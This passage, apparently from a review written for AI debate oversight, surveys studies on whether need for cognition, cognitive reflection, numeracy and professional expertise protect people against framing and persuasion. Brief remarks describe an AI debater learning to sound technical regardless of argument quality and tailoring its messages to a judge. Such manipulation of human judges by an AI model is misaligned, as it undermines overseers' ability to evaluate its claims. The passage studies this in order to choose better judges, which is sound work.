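Telling the strong arguments from the weak ones in these experiments takes attention but not much skill. A debate judge faces a harder task when a false argument has plausible data and looks as good as a true one. Pretest participants would rate that argument as strong, and the theory gives no reason to think that high scorers would reject it. So the experiments support only the claim that people who like thinking are better at ignoring arguments that most people would find poor on a close reading.

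People who score low in need for cognition also examine arguments when they have a reason to. Briñol and Petty list several such reasons: the topic affects them personally, the message is surprising, or the source might be untrustworthy. A judge in an AI debate knows from the start that one of the two debaters is probably defending a wrong answer. If knowing this has the same effect as an untrustworthy source, the gap between high and low scorers should be smaller in debates than in experiments with ordinary messages, and the trait would be less useful for choosing judges.

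The number of arguments deserves particular attention as a cue because an AI system can very easily produce more of them. Briñol and Petty describe a study in which Klein and Webster gave people three or nine arguments for an answering machine, either all strong or all weak. The study also measured need for closure, the wish for a definite answer and an end to uncertainty. The number of arguments mattered more than their quality to people high in need for closure, while people low in it focused more on quality.

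### What high scorers fall for

Thinking more about a message doesn't make the thinking objective. Mood can bias the thoughts of people who score high in need for cognition, according to Briñol and Petty. LeBoeuf and Shafir mention two persuasion studies in which high scorers were *more* affected by framing. In one, arguments framed to match people's mood persuaded only high scorers. In the other, messages about detecting illness worked better in a negative frame, but only for high scorers. Carnevale makes a similar point about priming, in which earlier material influences a later judgment. Thinking more about that material gives it more chances to do so.

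The order of the arguments also matters, and its effect depends on the format. When people hear a separate case for each side, high scorers tend to give more weight to the side they hear first. Briñol and Petty explain that they think hard about the first case, reach a conclusion and then interpret the second case in its light. When people receive similar information in a continuous stream, low scorers show more of this primacy effect, probably because they settle on an early impression and stop paying attention. A debate with one long speech per side might therefore bias more thoughtful judges toward the first speaker in a way that shorter, alternating statements would not. The Princeton students showed a similar pattern, since their second answers followed their first.

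Some cues work specifically on people who see themselves as thinkers. Wheeler, Briñol and Petty described products either as "intelligent, technical, and corporate" or as "glamorous, upper-class, and good looking". High scorers on need for cognition preferred the first kind of brand, and low scorers preferred the second. An AI debater trained against high-scoring judges could learn to sound technical whether or not it had a good argument.

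High need for cognition is sometimes associated with resistance to persuasion. High scorers tend to hold stronger attitudes, and when pairs of people had to reach a decision together, high scorers were both more persuasive and harder to persuade. This resistance helps if their initial position is right, but it is a risk when they judge debates, because a judge's first opinion may be unreliable.

People who score high in need for cognition examine their own thoughts more often than low scorers and are more likely to correct for a bias they suspect in themselves. Their attitudes can become more extreme when they reflect spontaneously, but when experimenters tell everyone to think, low scorers sometimes become more extreme instead. Briñol and Petty suggest that high scorers consider all sides when told to think. If so, the instructions people receive may matter about as much as their scores.

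### Taking in and giving in

It seems natural to suppose that some people are simply easier to persuade than others, and that the intelligent are harder. In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire gave a reason to doubt that any trait would work so simply. To be persuaded, a person has to take in the message (reception) and then accept it (yielding), so

probability of influence = probability of reception × probability of yielding once the message is received

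A trait can push reception and yielding in opposite directions. Intelligent people understand more of what they hear, but they may also be better at finding fault with it. If, from low to high intelligence, the probability of reception rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 and the probability of yielding falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3, multiplying them gives probabilities of influence of 0.27, 0.36 and 0.27. In this example, people of middling intelligence are the easiest to persuade.

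The pattern changes with the difficulty of the message. In the table, the yielding probabilities stay the same throughout. The probability of reception is 0.9 for everybody with the easy message, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 with the hard one.

| Intelligence | Reception | Yielding | Influence | Easy message | Hard message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
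| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

More intelligent people are harder to persuade with the easy message but easier to persuade with the hard one, because less intelligent people mostly don't follow its argument. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the model can fit almost any relationship between a trait and persuasion with some choice of numbers. A fair test therefore has to measure reception separately, for example with questions about the message's content.

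Rhodes and Wood compared McGuire's model with the accumulated experiments in a 1992 meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*. People with moderate self-esteem were more easily influenced than those with low or high self-esteem, a pattern the model allows. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. One explanation is that most messages in such experiments are short and clear, so nearly everyone takes them in and people differ mainly in how readily they yield.

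The intelligence result does not apply directly to debate judges. A debate on a technical subject is closer to the hard message, and an able judge may be more vulnerable to a sophisticated false argument than a judge who can't follow it. Intelligence is also a different trait from need for cognition. And McGuire's formula gives each person a single probability of yielding, whereas measuring how well a judge tells sound arguments from unsound ones would require a separate probability for each.

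The effect of need for closure is another reason to doubt that some people are generally persuadable. Briñol and Petty report that people high in this trait are easier than others to persuade when they know nothing about a topic, and harder when they already have an opinion. Accepting the message in the first case and keeping their opinion in the second both give them a definite answer quickly.

### Do groups differ much at all?

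In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock draws on many randomized experiments on political issues to argue that persuasive information moves nearly everyone slightly toward the position it supports, and moves different groups by about the same amount. Supporters and opponents of a policy therefore remain about as far apart as they were before. He finds little sign of backlash, in which people respond to opposing evidence by hardening their views.

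Earlier work with Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck on American campaign advertising supported the same conclusion. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average effects were small and varied little with the viewer's party, the type of advertisement or the stage of the campaign.

Coppock's samples are far larger than those in most research on need for cognition, which is a good reason to take his evidence seriously. When many small experiments test whether traits moderate an effect, some will find striking differences by chance, as may have happened with Smith and Levin. Coppock's evidence makes it less likely that a questionnaire can distinguish people who are easily swayed by arguments from people who aren't.

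Coppock's finding of parallel movement is less informative about whether people distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Coppock mostly compares political and demographic groups, each of which includes both people who enjoy thinking and people who avoid it. Even a comparison of people with high and low need for cognition scores could show parallel movement if it averaged over strong and weak arguments. Suppose strong arguments move high scorers by 8 points and weak ones move them by 2, while both kinds move low scorers by 5. With equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, both groups move by 5 points on average, although only the high scorers are responding to argument quality.

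Small average effects also limit how much groups can differ. If an advertisement moves opinion by two points overall, a group that moves twice as far as another moves only a point or two more, and even a large experiment may not detect that. The difference could matter more in a debate, where a single judge reads a long exchange and the arguments can change the verdict.

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin et al., 2023) provides some direct evidence that people differ in which messages persuade them. The study used pretests to predict which message would work best on which people. When all the messages were about the same policy, targeting them this way beat the alternative strategies by an average of 70 percent or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies studied, and targeting by more than one personal characteristic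 added no detectable benefit. An AI debater could tailor its messages further, because it can adjust to what a particular judge says during the debate.

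## Cognitive reflection and numeracy

Tests of cognitive reflection and numeracy have right answers, unlike the need for cognition questionnaire, so they should better predict who resists framing. Sometimes they do, but the two tests overlap, so it is hard to tell which ability explains the resistance.

### Two steps in one problem

To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a test-taker has to reject the tempting answer of ten cents and then find the right price. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + $1.00, so 2*x* + $1.00 = $1.10 and *x* is five cents. Frederick thought that finding the right price was easy, and that anyone who caught the error had practically solved the problem.

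In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) report how a diverse internet sample of American adults answered the bat-and-ball problem. Seventy-eight percent gave the tempting answer of ten cents, 14 percent answered correctly, and 8 percent gave some other wrong answer. So more than a third of those who avoided the tempting answer still got the problem wrong. Sinayev and Peters also cite an experiment in which people got 58 percent of similar problems wrong, although those problems had no tempting answer. In one, a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, so the bagel costs 12 cents.

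A low reflection score may mean that someone didn't check their first answer, which itself takes some arithmetic, or that they checked it and couldn't do the algebra. Numeracy scores can be ambiguous too, because some numeracy tests include the reflection questions. Sinayev and Peters list five published factor analyses of the two kinds of question, and in four of them a single underlying ability accounted for both.

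### What the reflection test predicts

The best-known case for the reflection test comes from Toplak, West and Stanovich, who gave it to 346 people at a large university in 2011, most of them first-year students. The participants also answered 15 bias problems, including the disease problem, and five logic problems. They completed vocabulary and pattern-reasoning tests from a standard intelligence test, three tests of executive functioning (working memory and the control of attention), and three questionnaires about how they think.

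Reflection scores correlated at 0.42 with performance on the bias problems and 0.49 with a composite of the bias and logic problems. The intelligence tests explained 17.3 percent of the variation in the composite, executive functioning a further 5.6 percent and the questionnaires 2.1 percent. When Toplak and colleagues added the reflection test last, it explained another 11.2 percent. They concluded that people are "cognitive misers", who settle for the first answer that comes to mind. On this view, intelligence tests measure how much mental power people have, while the reflection test measures whether they use it when an easy answer is available.

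This is good evidence about bias problems in general but weak evidence about framing. The disease problem was only one of the 15, and the students saw both versions of it, so they got credit for giving the same answer twice. Toplak and colleagues also didn't measure numeracy. The closest measure was a working-memory test that involved adding single digits. Several of the bias problems were about probability or sample size, which gave a test full of arithmetic an advantage over a vocabulary test.

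### Separating reflection from arithmetic

Sinayev and Peters scored the same reflection problems in two ways. Reflection was the share of a person's answers that were not the tempting ones, and calculation was the share of those remaining answers that were correct. Someone who says the ball costs seven cents gets credit for reflection but not for calculation. In their first study, which used five reflection problems, a statistical model with two abilities fitted the answers much better than a model with one. They measured numeracy with six questions that had no tempting wrong answer.

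The researchers then measured what they called framing inconsistency. Participants estimated the chances of various events in their own lives, including four pairs of opposites, such as having a car accident in the next five years and driving accident-free over that time. The two chances should add up to 100 percent, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the total was off by 10 points or more. Participants in the first study averaged 1.27 inconsistent pairs out of four.

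The table gives regression coefficients. Each coefficient is the change in the number of inconsistent pairs for each additional unit of an ability, with demographics and the other abilities in the column held constant. The two studies scored reflection and calculation differently, so the sizes of the coefficients can't be compared across studies.

| Ability | Study 1 (1,225 people), numeracy left out | Study 1, numeracy included | Study 2 (926 people), numeracy included |
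|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.07 (*p* = 0.15) | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (*p* = 0.81) |
| Calculation | −0.12 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.09 (*p* = 0.01) | −0.05 (*p* = 0.07) |
| Numeracy | | −0.13 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.16 (*p* = 0.002) |

On its own, reflection was correlated with the number of inconsistencies at −0.20 in the first study and −0.12 in the second, but it did not predict them once calculation and numeracy were in the model. The effects of numeracy were also small. In the first study, a person one standard deviation above average in numeracy had 0.13 fewer inconsistent pairs. The whole model, including demographics, explained 9 percent of the variation in the first study and 4 percent in the second.

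Numeracy may not deserve all the credit. Making two percentages add up to 100 is a numerical task, and Sinayev and Peters chose it for the first study because they wanted a bias that calculation might predict better than reflection. It also differs from the disease problem because nobody chooses between options. The reflection scores were less reliable than the numeracy scores (0.54 versus 0.67), and when two predictors are correlated, the less reliable one tends to show a weaker effect, even if it matters. Sinayev and Peters think this gap is too small to explain their results. Careless people who type nonsense also get credit for reflection, because nonsense isn't the tempting answer, but removing the few who obviously did this made little difference.

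The first objection is weaker for the second study, which also combined seven measures, including overconfidence, impatience and risk aversion, into one score. Beyond what demographics and intelligence explained, reflection explained 0.4 percent of the variation in this score, calculation 1 percent and numeracy 2 percent. So numeracy's advantage wasn't limited to sums that must come to 100, though all these figures are tiny.

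Mandel and Kapler cite a later review arguing that the reflection test predicts many things numeracy can't account for, and another study concluding that reflection and numeracy both contribute to the score. They also cite a study of response times, in which people gave the tempting wrong answer faster than the correct one on only one of the three original questions, the bat-and-ball problem. If people don't reach wrong answers faster, it is less clear that those answers come from a failure to stop and think.

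For problems that contain numbers, numeracy is the better-supported predictor. It is still unclear whether a habit of checking one's first reaction helps with other problems. Sinayev and Peters suggest testing this with trick questions that need no arithmetic, such as syllogisms with a believable but invalid conclusion. These questions would also be a better test for debate judges, because misleading arguments often contain no numbers. Another drawback of using the original three questions to select people is that they have appeared in newspapers, on the radio and in many online surveys, and people who have seen them before do better.

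### How numeracy could weaken a frame

Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, asked people to rate the work of five psychology students from their exam scores. One group read that Emily, for example, got 74 percent of her answers correct, and another read that she got 26 percent incorrect. People gave higher ratings when they read the percentage correct, and the difference was larger among less numerate people. Self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, didn't explain the result.

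Peters and colleagues proposed that numerate people convert one frame into the other. Someone who reads "74 percent correct" and thinks "so 26 percent wrong" has both frames in mind. Need for cognition alone doesn't seem to prompt this subtraction, which would explain why mathematical skill mattered in Simon and colleagues' first study. Peters and colleagues also suggested that numerate people pay more attention to the size of a number, while less numerate people respond more to the words around it and the feelings they arouse.

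The second idea makes a prediction of its own. If less numerate people neglect the numbers, changing the numbers should affect them less. *Outcome proportions, numeracy, and attribute‐framing bias* (2020) reports two tests of this. In the first, 139 undergraduates rated how likely they were to choose a course, given statements such as "There is a 75% chance that the lecturer will upload the presentations" or the equivalent 25 percent chance that the lecturer would not. The framing effects, in standard deviations, were about twice as large in the less numerate half of the sample:

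| Chance of the good outcome / bad outcome | Less numerate | More numerate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 75% / 25% | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.75 | 0.42 |

But a 90 percent chance of something good pleased students more than a 60 percent chance did, and the difference was about the same in the less numerate half as in the more numerate half. The second experiment, with an online panel, also gave no support to the idea that less numerate people neglect the numbers. Conversion is therefore the more plausible of the two mechanisms, although neither experiment checked whether numerate people actually converted anything.

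### Choosing between a sure thing and a gamble

Exam scores and course descriptions involve attribute framing. The advantage of numeracy is much less clear in the disease problem, where people also have to weigh a certain outcome against a gamble. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) gave 108 marketing students at the University of Iowa five problems modelled on the disease problem. Each student saw all five in the same frame. They first rated how strongly they preferred one option over the other on a seven-point scale, and later rated the certain option and the gamble separately.

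Two of the problems produced no framing effect, and Peters and Levin dropped them from the main analysis. In the other three, the loss wording moved preferences towards the gamble by 1.29 points among less numerate students and by 1.00 point among more numerate ones. This difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The two groups differed more when students rated the certain option by itself, a task much like an attribute-framing problem. The gap between wordings was then 1.27 points for the less numerate and 0.40 for the more numerate.

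Peters and Levin then asked what predicted each group's preferences in the full problem.

| Predictor of preferring the gamble | Less numerate | More numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording rather than loss wording | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Rating of the certain option | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Rating of the gamble | 0.04 | 0.43 |

More numerate students preferred the gamble if they had rated it highly and the certain option poorly. The less numerate students' preferences depended on the wording and had almost nothing to do with their ratings. Across all five problems, the preference implied by a student's two ratings correlated with their actual preference at 0.45 among the more numerate and 0.09 among the less numerate. Need for cognition did not predict any of these differences.

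This looks like the weighing of numbers that Peters and colleagues had in mind, but Peters and Levin raise another possibility. All the students answered the full problems first, so the more numerate ones may only have been better at matching their later ratings to their earlier choices. The Princeton students high in need for cognition similarly matched their second answers to their first.

More careful weighing also didn't prevent a framing effect. Across the five problems, numerate students rated the gamble 0.61 points higher under the loss wording than under the gain wording, as prospect theory predicts, while less numerate students showed no such difference. The frame seems to have influenced the two groups in different ways but with nearly the same end result. Converting one wording into the other resolves an exam-score problem, because 74 percent right and 26 percent wrong are the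 same result. But in the disease problem, calculation shows only that both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person who has worked that out still has to choose between them.

These are all correlations, and numerate people also differ from others in education, income and other ways. For more direct evidence, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, trained people in approximate arithmetic and found that this made their judgments of risk more consistent. Consistency across judgments is the outcome for which Sinayev and Peters found numeracy useful, but it isn't the same as resisting a single frame.

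### Intelligence and single frames

When people see only one frame, intelligence seems to protect them no better than reflection or numeracy does. In the seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability, including framing effects, anchoring (being pulled towards a number mentioned beforehand), sunk costs and myside bias (weighing evidence according to one's own side of an issue). *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from Stanovich's research group published by the British Psychological Society, links most of these null results to between-subjects designs, in which each participant sees only one version of a problem.

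Ability did help with some biases, such as denominator neglect, which leads people to draw from a tray with 8 winning marbles out of 100 rather than from one with 1 out of 10. The marble problem gives people all the numbers they need to find their mistake. Someone who reads only that 200 people will be saved has no sign of a mistake, so extra ability doesn't help. This would also explain why the reflection test predicted performance well in 2011, when the students saw both versions of the disease problem.

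Most of this work used university students, who differ less in ability than the public does. A narrow range shrinks correlations, so weak correlations in these samples don't show that intelligence is unrelated to rational judgment. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that scores on tests of rationality correlate with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But such tests often add up scores from many different tasks, so a person can score well overall without resisting framing at all.

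### Four thinking styles at once

Mandel and Kapler's two experiments measured several traits in the same people. Participants took the three-question reflection test, an actively open-minded thinking questionnaire and the need for cognition scale. They also rated their own skill with numbers, for instance at working out the price of a shirt at 25 percent off. In the investment problem, participants read that they would keep "exactly" one third of their money, or lose "exactly" two thirds, so that nobody could interpret the amounts as minimums.

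| Correlation with following the frame | Experiment 1 (190 students) | Experiment 2 (316 online workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Self-rated numeracy | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Need for cognition | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If these traits protected people from framing, the correlations would be negative. The only significant one, 0.16 for reflection, was positive, meaning that students who did well on the reflection test followed the frame slightly more often. (Mandel and Kapler describe this as the predicted direction, but their scoring implies the opposite.) The positive correlation was probably an accident of random assignment. Better reflectors were assigned more often to the gain condition, where choices that followed the frame were more common anyway, and allowing for this reduced the correlation to a non-significant 0.11.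 Adding all the thinking styles to the model did not significantly improve its predictions in either experiment.

With 316 people, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.11, so the raw data would probably have shown a protective effect much larger than that. The true effect could be larger, because each person made only one choice. The experiments also provide little evidence about numeracy as a skill, because they used self-ratings, which correlate with scores on numeracy tests at only about 0.4 to 0.7. In other studies, it was test scores that predicted smaller framing effects.

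As Mandel and Kapler rightly point out, this literature may look so contradictory because the true relationship is weak. If so, some studies will reach statistical significance and others won't, depending on sample size and luck, and the positive and negative results don't need separate explanations.

### Numerate people and the debt ceiling

A weak protective effect can't easily explain the results of Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024) in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*. They surveyed 2,813 American adults on 27 May 2023, just after the White House and Republican negotiators announced a deal to raise the government's debt limit. Participants imagined that the decision would affect 6 million jobs. Deal A was described either as preserving 2 million of those jobs for certain or as losing 4 million for certain. Deal B was a gamble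 with the same odds as in the disease problem.

The usual framing effect appeared, as 67 percent chose the certain deal under the gain wording and 41 percent under the loss wording. But the effect was stronger among more numerate people. After adjusting for education, politics, personality and other differences, Fitz and colleagues estimated that 72 percent of the more numerate half would choose the certain deal under the gain wording and 37 percent under the loss wording, a gap of 35 points. For the less numerate half, the estimates were 63 and 44 percent, a gap of 19 points.

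Numerate people may get more meaning and feeling out of numbers, which can cause errors in judgment. In a 2006 study by Peters and colleagues, for example, numerate people were more likely than others to rate an inferior bet as attractive. Fitz and colleagues also mention that numerate people may concentrate on calculation at the expense of the gist.

Numerate people were more susceptible to framing when they had a high need for cognition. Under the loss wording, the estimated share of numerate people choosing the gamble rose from 51 to 74 percent as need for cognition went from low to high, while the share among less numerate people fell from 76 to 37 percent. Simon and colleagues found almost the reverse in their much smaller study.

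One reason for caution is that careless people do badly on numeracy tests and also choose more or less at random, which would shrink the framing effect in the less numerate half. Fitz and colleagues excluded 650 people who failed an attention check, but one check won't catch every careless person. Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the need-for-cognition pattern, though.

The conflict with earlier studies may also come from the cutoffs researchers used. Fitz and colleagues and Peters and Levin both used 11-question numeracy tests and split their samples at the median. The median score was 7 in the national survey, but students in Iowa needed at least 10 to count as numerate. Most of the "less numerate" students had scored 8 or 9, which would have put them in the upper half of the survey. So framing effects could grow with numeracy at the lower end of the scale, as more people understand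 the numbers well enough to react to them, and shrink at the upper end, where people start converting one frame into the other. A similar pattern would follow from McGuire's distinction between taking in a message and yielding to it. Nobody has tested this directly, but if the pattern holds, a screening test with a modest pass mark could select the people whom framing affects most.

### Motivated numeracy

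Numerate people could also use their skill to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this idea in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), using a problem that most people get wrong. Toplak and colleagues had used a similar one. Suppose that 200 patients who took a drug recovered and 100 did not, while 75 patients who didn't take it recovered and 25 did not. Patients did better without the drug, since 75 percent of the untreated patients recovered, compared with 67 percent of the treated ones. But the drug seems to work if one compares the 200 recoveries only with the 100 failures, or only with the 75 recoveries in the other group.

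Kahan and colleagues gave problems with this structure to 1,111 American adults. Some saw numbers about a cream for skin rashes, and others saw numbers about whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Each problem had two versions with the same numbers but swapped outcome labels, which reversed the correct conclusion.

Numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, accuracy fell and answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics. They argue that this makes sense for the individual, because one citizen's mistake about gun laws has no effect on policy, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues about guns can harm that person.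 They expect the effect to be rare, because few factual questions become signs of group loyalty.

The finding became famous, but it has not held up well. It depends on an interaction between numeracy, politics and the direction of the evidence, which takes a very large sample to estimate, and the study averaged fewer than 300 people per version. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it in an experiment on reducing bias. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether their experiment was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) also failed to reproduce the effect, and that objection is harder to make against it because it had high statistical power and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

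The failed replications are evidence against the claim that numeracy makes political bias worse, but they don't show that numeracy reduces it. Stanovich and West's results for myside bias suggest that general ability doesn't reduce political bias either. Numerate people with a stake in the answer may therefore read the evidence no more fairly than anyone else.

### Effect sizes compared

The figures in this table are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. "One frame" means each person saw a single version of a problem.

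| Predictor | Task | Design | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 15 bias problems combined (Toplak and colleagues) | Both frames for the framing problem | Correlation with avoiding bias: 0.42 |
| Reflection without calculation | Probabilities of opposite events (Sinayev and Peters) | Both frames | −0.06 and −0.01 inconsistent pairs per unit, neither significant |
| Numeracy | Probabilities of opposite events (Sinayev and Peters) | Both frames | −0.13 and −0.16 inconsistent pairs per unit |
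| Numeracy | Rating a course (*Outcome proportions, numeracy, and attribute‐framing bias*) | One frame | Framing effect of 0.75 to 1.39 standard deviations if less numerate, 0.34 to 0.76 if more numerate |
| Numeracy | Rating a certain option by itself (Peters and Levin) | One frame | Framing effect of 1.27 points if less numerate, 0.40 if more numerate |
| Numeracy | Certain option against gamble (Peters and Levin) | One frame | Framing effect of 1.29 points if less numerate, 1.00 if more numerate; difference not significant |
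| Numeracy | Debt-ceiling deals (Fitz and colleagues) | One frame | Framing effect of 19 percentage points if less numerate, 35 if more numerate |
| Cognitive ability | Framing and other classic biases (Stanovich and West) | One frame | No correlation |
| Cognitive reflection test | Investment choice (Mandel and Kapler) | One frame | Correlation with following the frame: 0.16 (0.11 adjusted) and −0.02 |
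| Self-rated numeracy | Investment choice (Mandel and Kapler) | One frame | Correlation with following the frame: −0.04 in both experiments |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Investment choice (Mandel and Kapler) | One frame | Correlation with following the frame: 0.12 and 0.08, neither significant |
| Need for cognition | Investment choice (Mandel and Kapler) | One frame | Correlation with following the frame: 0.05 and 0.10, neither significant |

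## Domain expertise

Numeracy can help someone notice that two descriptions are equivalent. Subject knowledge could also help, because an expert can check a claim against what they already know. Researchers have mostly tested for this by giving professionals the same framing problems as laypeople, or versions rewritten to resemble the professionals' work.

### Survival rates and death rates

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, 1982) reports the best-known experiment on physicians. In it, 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of 100 patients die after each treatment, and others read how many survive.

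| Time | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 die / 90 live | none die / all live |
| By one year | 32 dead / 68 alive | 23 dead / 77 alive |
| By five years | 66 dead / 34 alive | 78 dead / 22 alive |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that framing affected experienced physicians at least as much as patients when they chose between surgery and radiation. Among physicians, 84 percent chose surgery after reading survival rates, compared with 50 percent after reading death rates. Across all participants, 18 percent chose radiation under the survival wording and 44 percent under the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman think radiation's advantage seems larger when described as a cut in the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero than as a rise in survival from 90 to 100 percent.

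Part of this may come from readers mistakenly adding up cumulative figures. The 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during treatment. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 50 each from medicine, statistics and other subjects. The share choosing surgery fell from 81 percent with the survival wording to 20 percent with the mortality wording, and the effect was significant in all three groups. Most students who read the death rates thought something was wrong with the numbers. One added up 10, 32 and 66 and complained that this made 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato listed the new deaths in each period instead, the framing effect disappeared.

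Cumulative figures can't explain the results of a simpler experiment, which Berthet (2022) cites in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*. In a mail survey, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients read about a hypothetical drug trial in one of four formats. The table shows how many thought the new drug was more effective than the old one.

| Results of the trial | Doctors | Patients |
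|---|---|---|
| 96% survive on the new drug, 94% on the old | 52% | 52% |
| 4% die on the new drug, 6% on the old | 68% | 67% |
| The new drug cuts deaths by a third | 94% | 89% |
| All three descriptions | 70% | 71% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was significant. About 300 doctors and 300 patients saw each format, so a gap much wider than 8 points would probably have been significant. "A third" doesn't show how many patients die, but doctors regularly see claims like this and should be the ones to ask for that number.

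Results from other medical studies are more mixed. Berthet summarizes a review of 213 studies of bias in medical decisions, 72 of which looked at gain and loss framing. Of those 72, 28 confirmed an effect, another 28 found it only in a subgroup, and 16 found none. Only about a third of the 213 studies tested medical personnel, so these counts are weak evidence about doctors in particular.

### One patient, two sets of notes

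Doctors often hear about a patient from a colleague, whose description can steer the diagnosis. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), emergency and internal medicine doctors read one of two accounts of a patient with signs of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Both accounts gave the same objective facts, but one was framed towards an embolism and the other away from it. Every doctor who read the first account considered an embolism, but only half of those who read the second did. The study found no effect of seniority, but it had only 69 participants, according to JournalFeed's *Framing Bias*, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

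*Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (Monick and Zhang, 2025) tested slightly adapted versions of the same cases on 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia. One version opened with recent surgery and used textbook terms such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same findings through the text and used "blood-tinged sputum" and "heart rate of 110 bpm" instead. The textbook version made physicians more likely to list an embolism, and years of practice again had no significant effect.

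Any doctor knows that hemoptysis means coughing up blood, so few frames would be easier for them to translate. The suggestive wording pointed to the intended diagnosis, so the physicians who erred were those who missed the embolism when the case was described in plainer language.

Expertise did seem to improve accuracy. Thirty-two of the 39 physicians named the embolism in one version or the other. In *Does Cognitive Frame Affect Clinical Reasoning Among Medical Students?*, Zhang, Belko and Monick (2025) gave 183 medical students a similar pair of descriptions, and only 29.5 percent named the embolism. The wording affected the students too, and among those who read the suggestive version, the diagnosis depended on their year of study. One possible reason is that a word like "tachycardia" can't influence students who haven't yet learned what it suggests. In McGuire's terms, training would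 improve reception and so make some frames effective.

One recent experiment found no effect, but its time limit makes it hard to learn much from the result. Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, put 34 junior anaesthetic doctors through a simulated emergency in which mucus blocked a patient's breathing tube. Half had read that the patient was healthy and half that the patient had poorly controlled asthma, which suggests a different cause. The median time to the right diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups. The simulation allowed only 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen began to fall, so at least half of each group used all the available time or never made the diagnosis. The experiment therefore couldn't have measured much extra delay from a misleading handover.

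A patient's manner can also act like rhetoric. epocrates' *Do irritable patients influence physician judgment?* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 134 emergency physicians, in which irritable patients affected how physicians felt and how credible they found the patient, but not their diagnostic decisions. Perhaps a practised diagnostic routine keeps physicians' impressions of a patient from changing their decisions. A debate judge has no such routine and may have to decide partly on which debater seems credible.

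### Legal judges

Legal judges resemble debate judges more than doctors do, because their job is to hear two opposed sides. *Judging by Heuristic* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2002) describes experiments, first published in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, with 167 US federal magistrate judges. To test framing, the researchers asked the judges whether a party should settle a lawsuit. Settling gives a plaintiff a certain gain instead of a gamble on a larger one, and gives a defendant a certain loss instead of a gamble on a larger one. Judges who considered the case from the plaintiff's side were more likely to recommend settling, as prospect theory predicts.

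The effect was significant, although it seemed somewhat weaker than in laypeople. This is also a looser kind of framing than the disease problem, because the plaintiff and the defendant are different people and could reasonably be given different advice.

The anchoring result is harder to excuse because the anchor carried no information about the injury being judged. The judges read about a serious personal injury and decided how much to award. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it supposedly fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, which only determines which court hears a case. Those who ruled on the motion awarded an average of $882,000, about 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average for the others.

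Lawyers' sentencing recommendations can also act as anchors. In one study that Berthet describes, criminal trial judges gave average sentences of 24.4 months when the prosecutor asked for 34 and 17.6 months when the prosecutor asked for 12. Experience on the bench made no difference. In a later experiment, judges were swayed even when a throw of dice had determined the number, so it could not count as evidence of the crime's seriousness, as a prosecutor's request might reasonably do. The defence's recommendation also moved towards the prosecutor's, which suggests that speaking last may be less of an advantage than it seems.

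The same researchers gave judges the cognitive reflection test in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). Thirty-one percent got all three questions wrong and 15 percent got all three right, according to Mass Law Blog. These figures are close to the 33 and 17 percent in Frederick's original sample, which consisted mostly of students. The blog objects that lawyers are bad at maths and may be good at a different kind of analysis. This objection is fair, given how much arithmetic the test requires, but the anchoring results don't depend on algebra.

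### Philosophers

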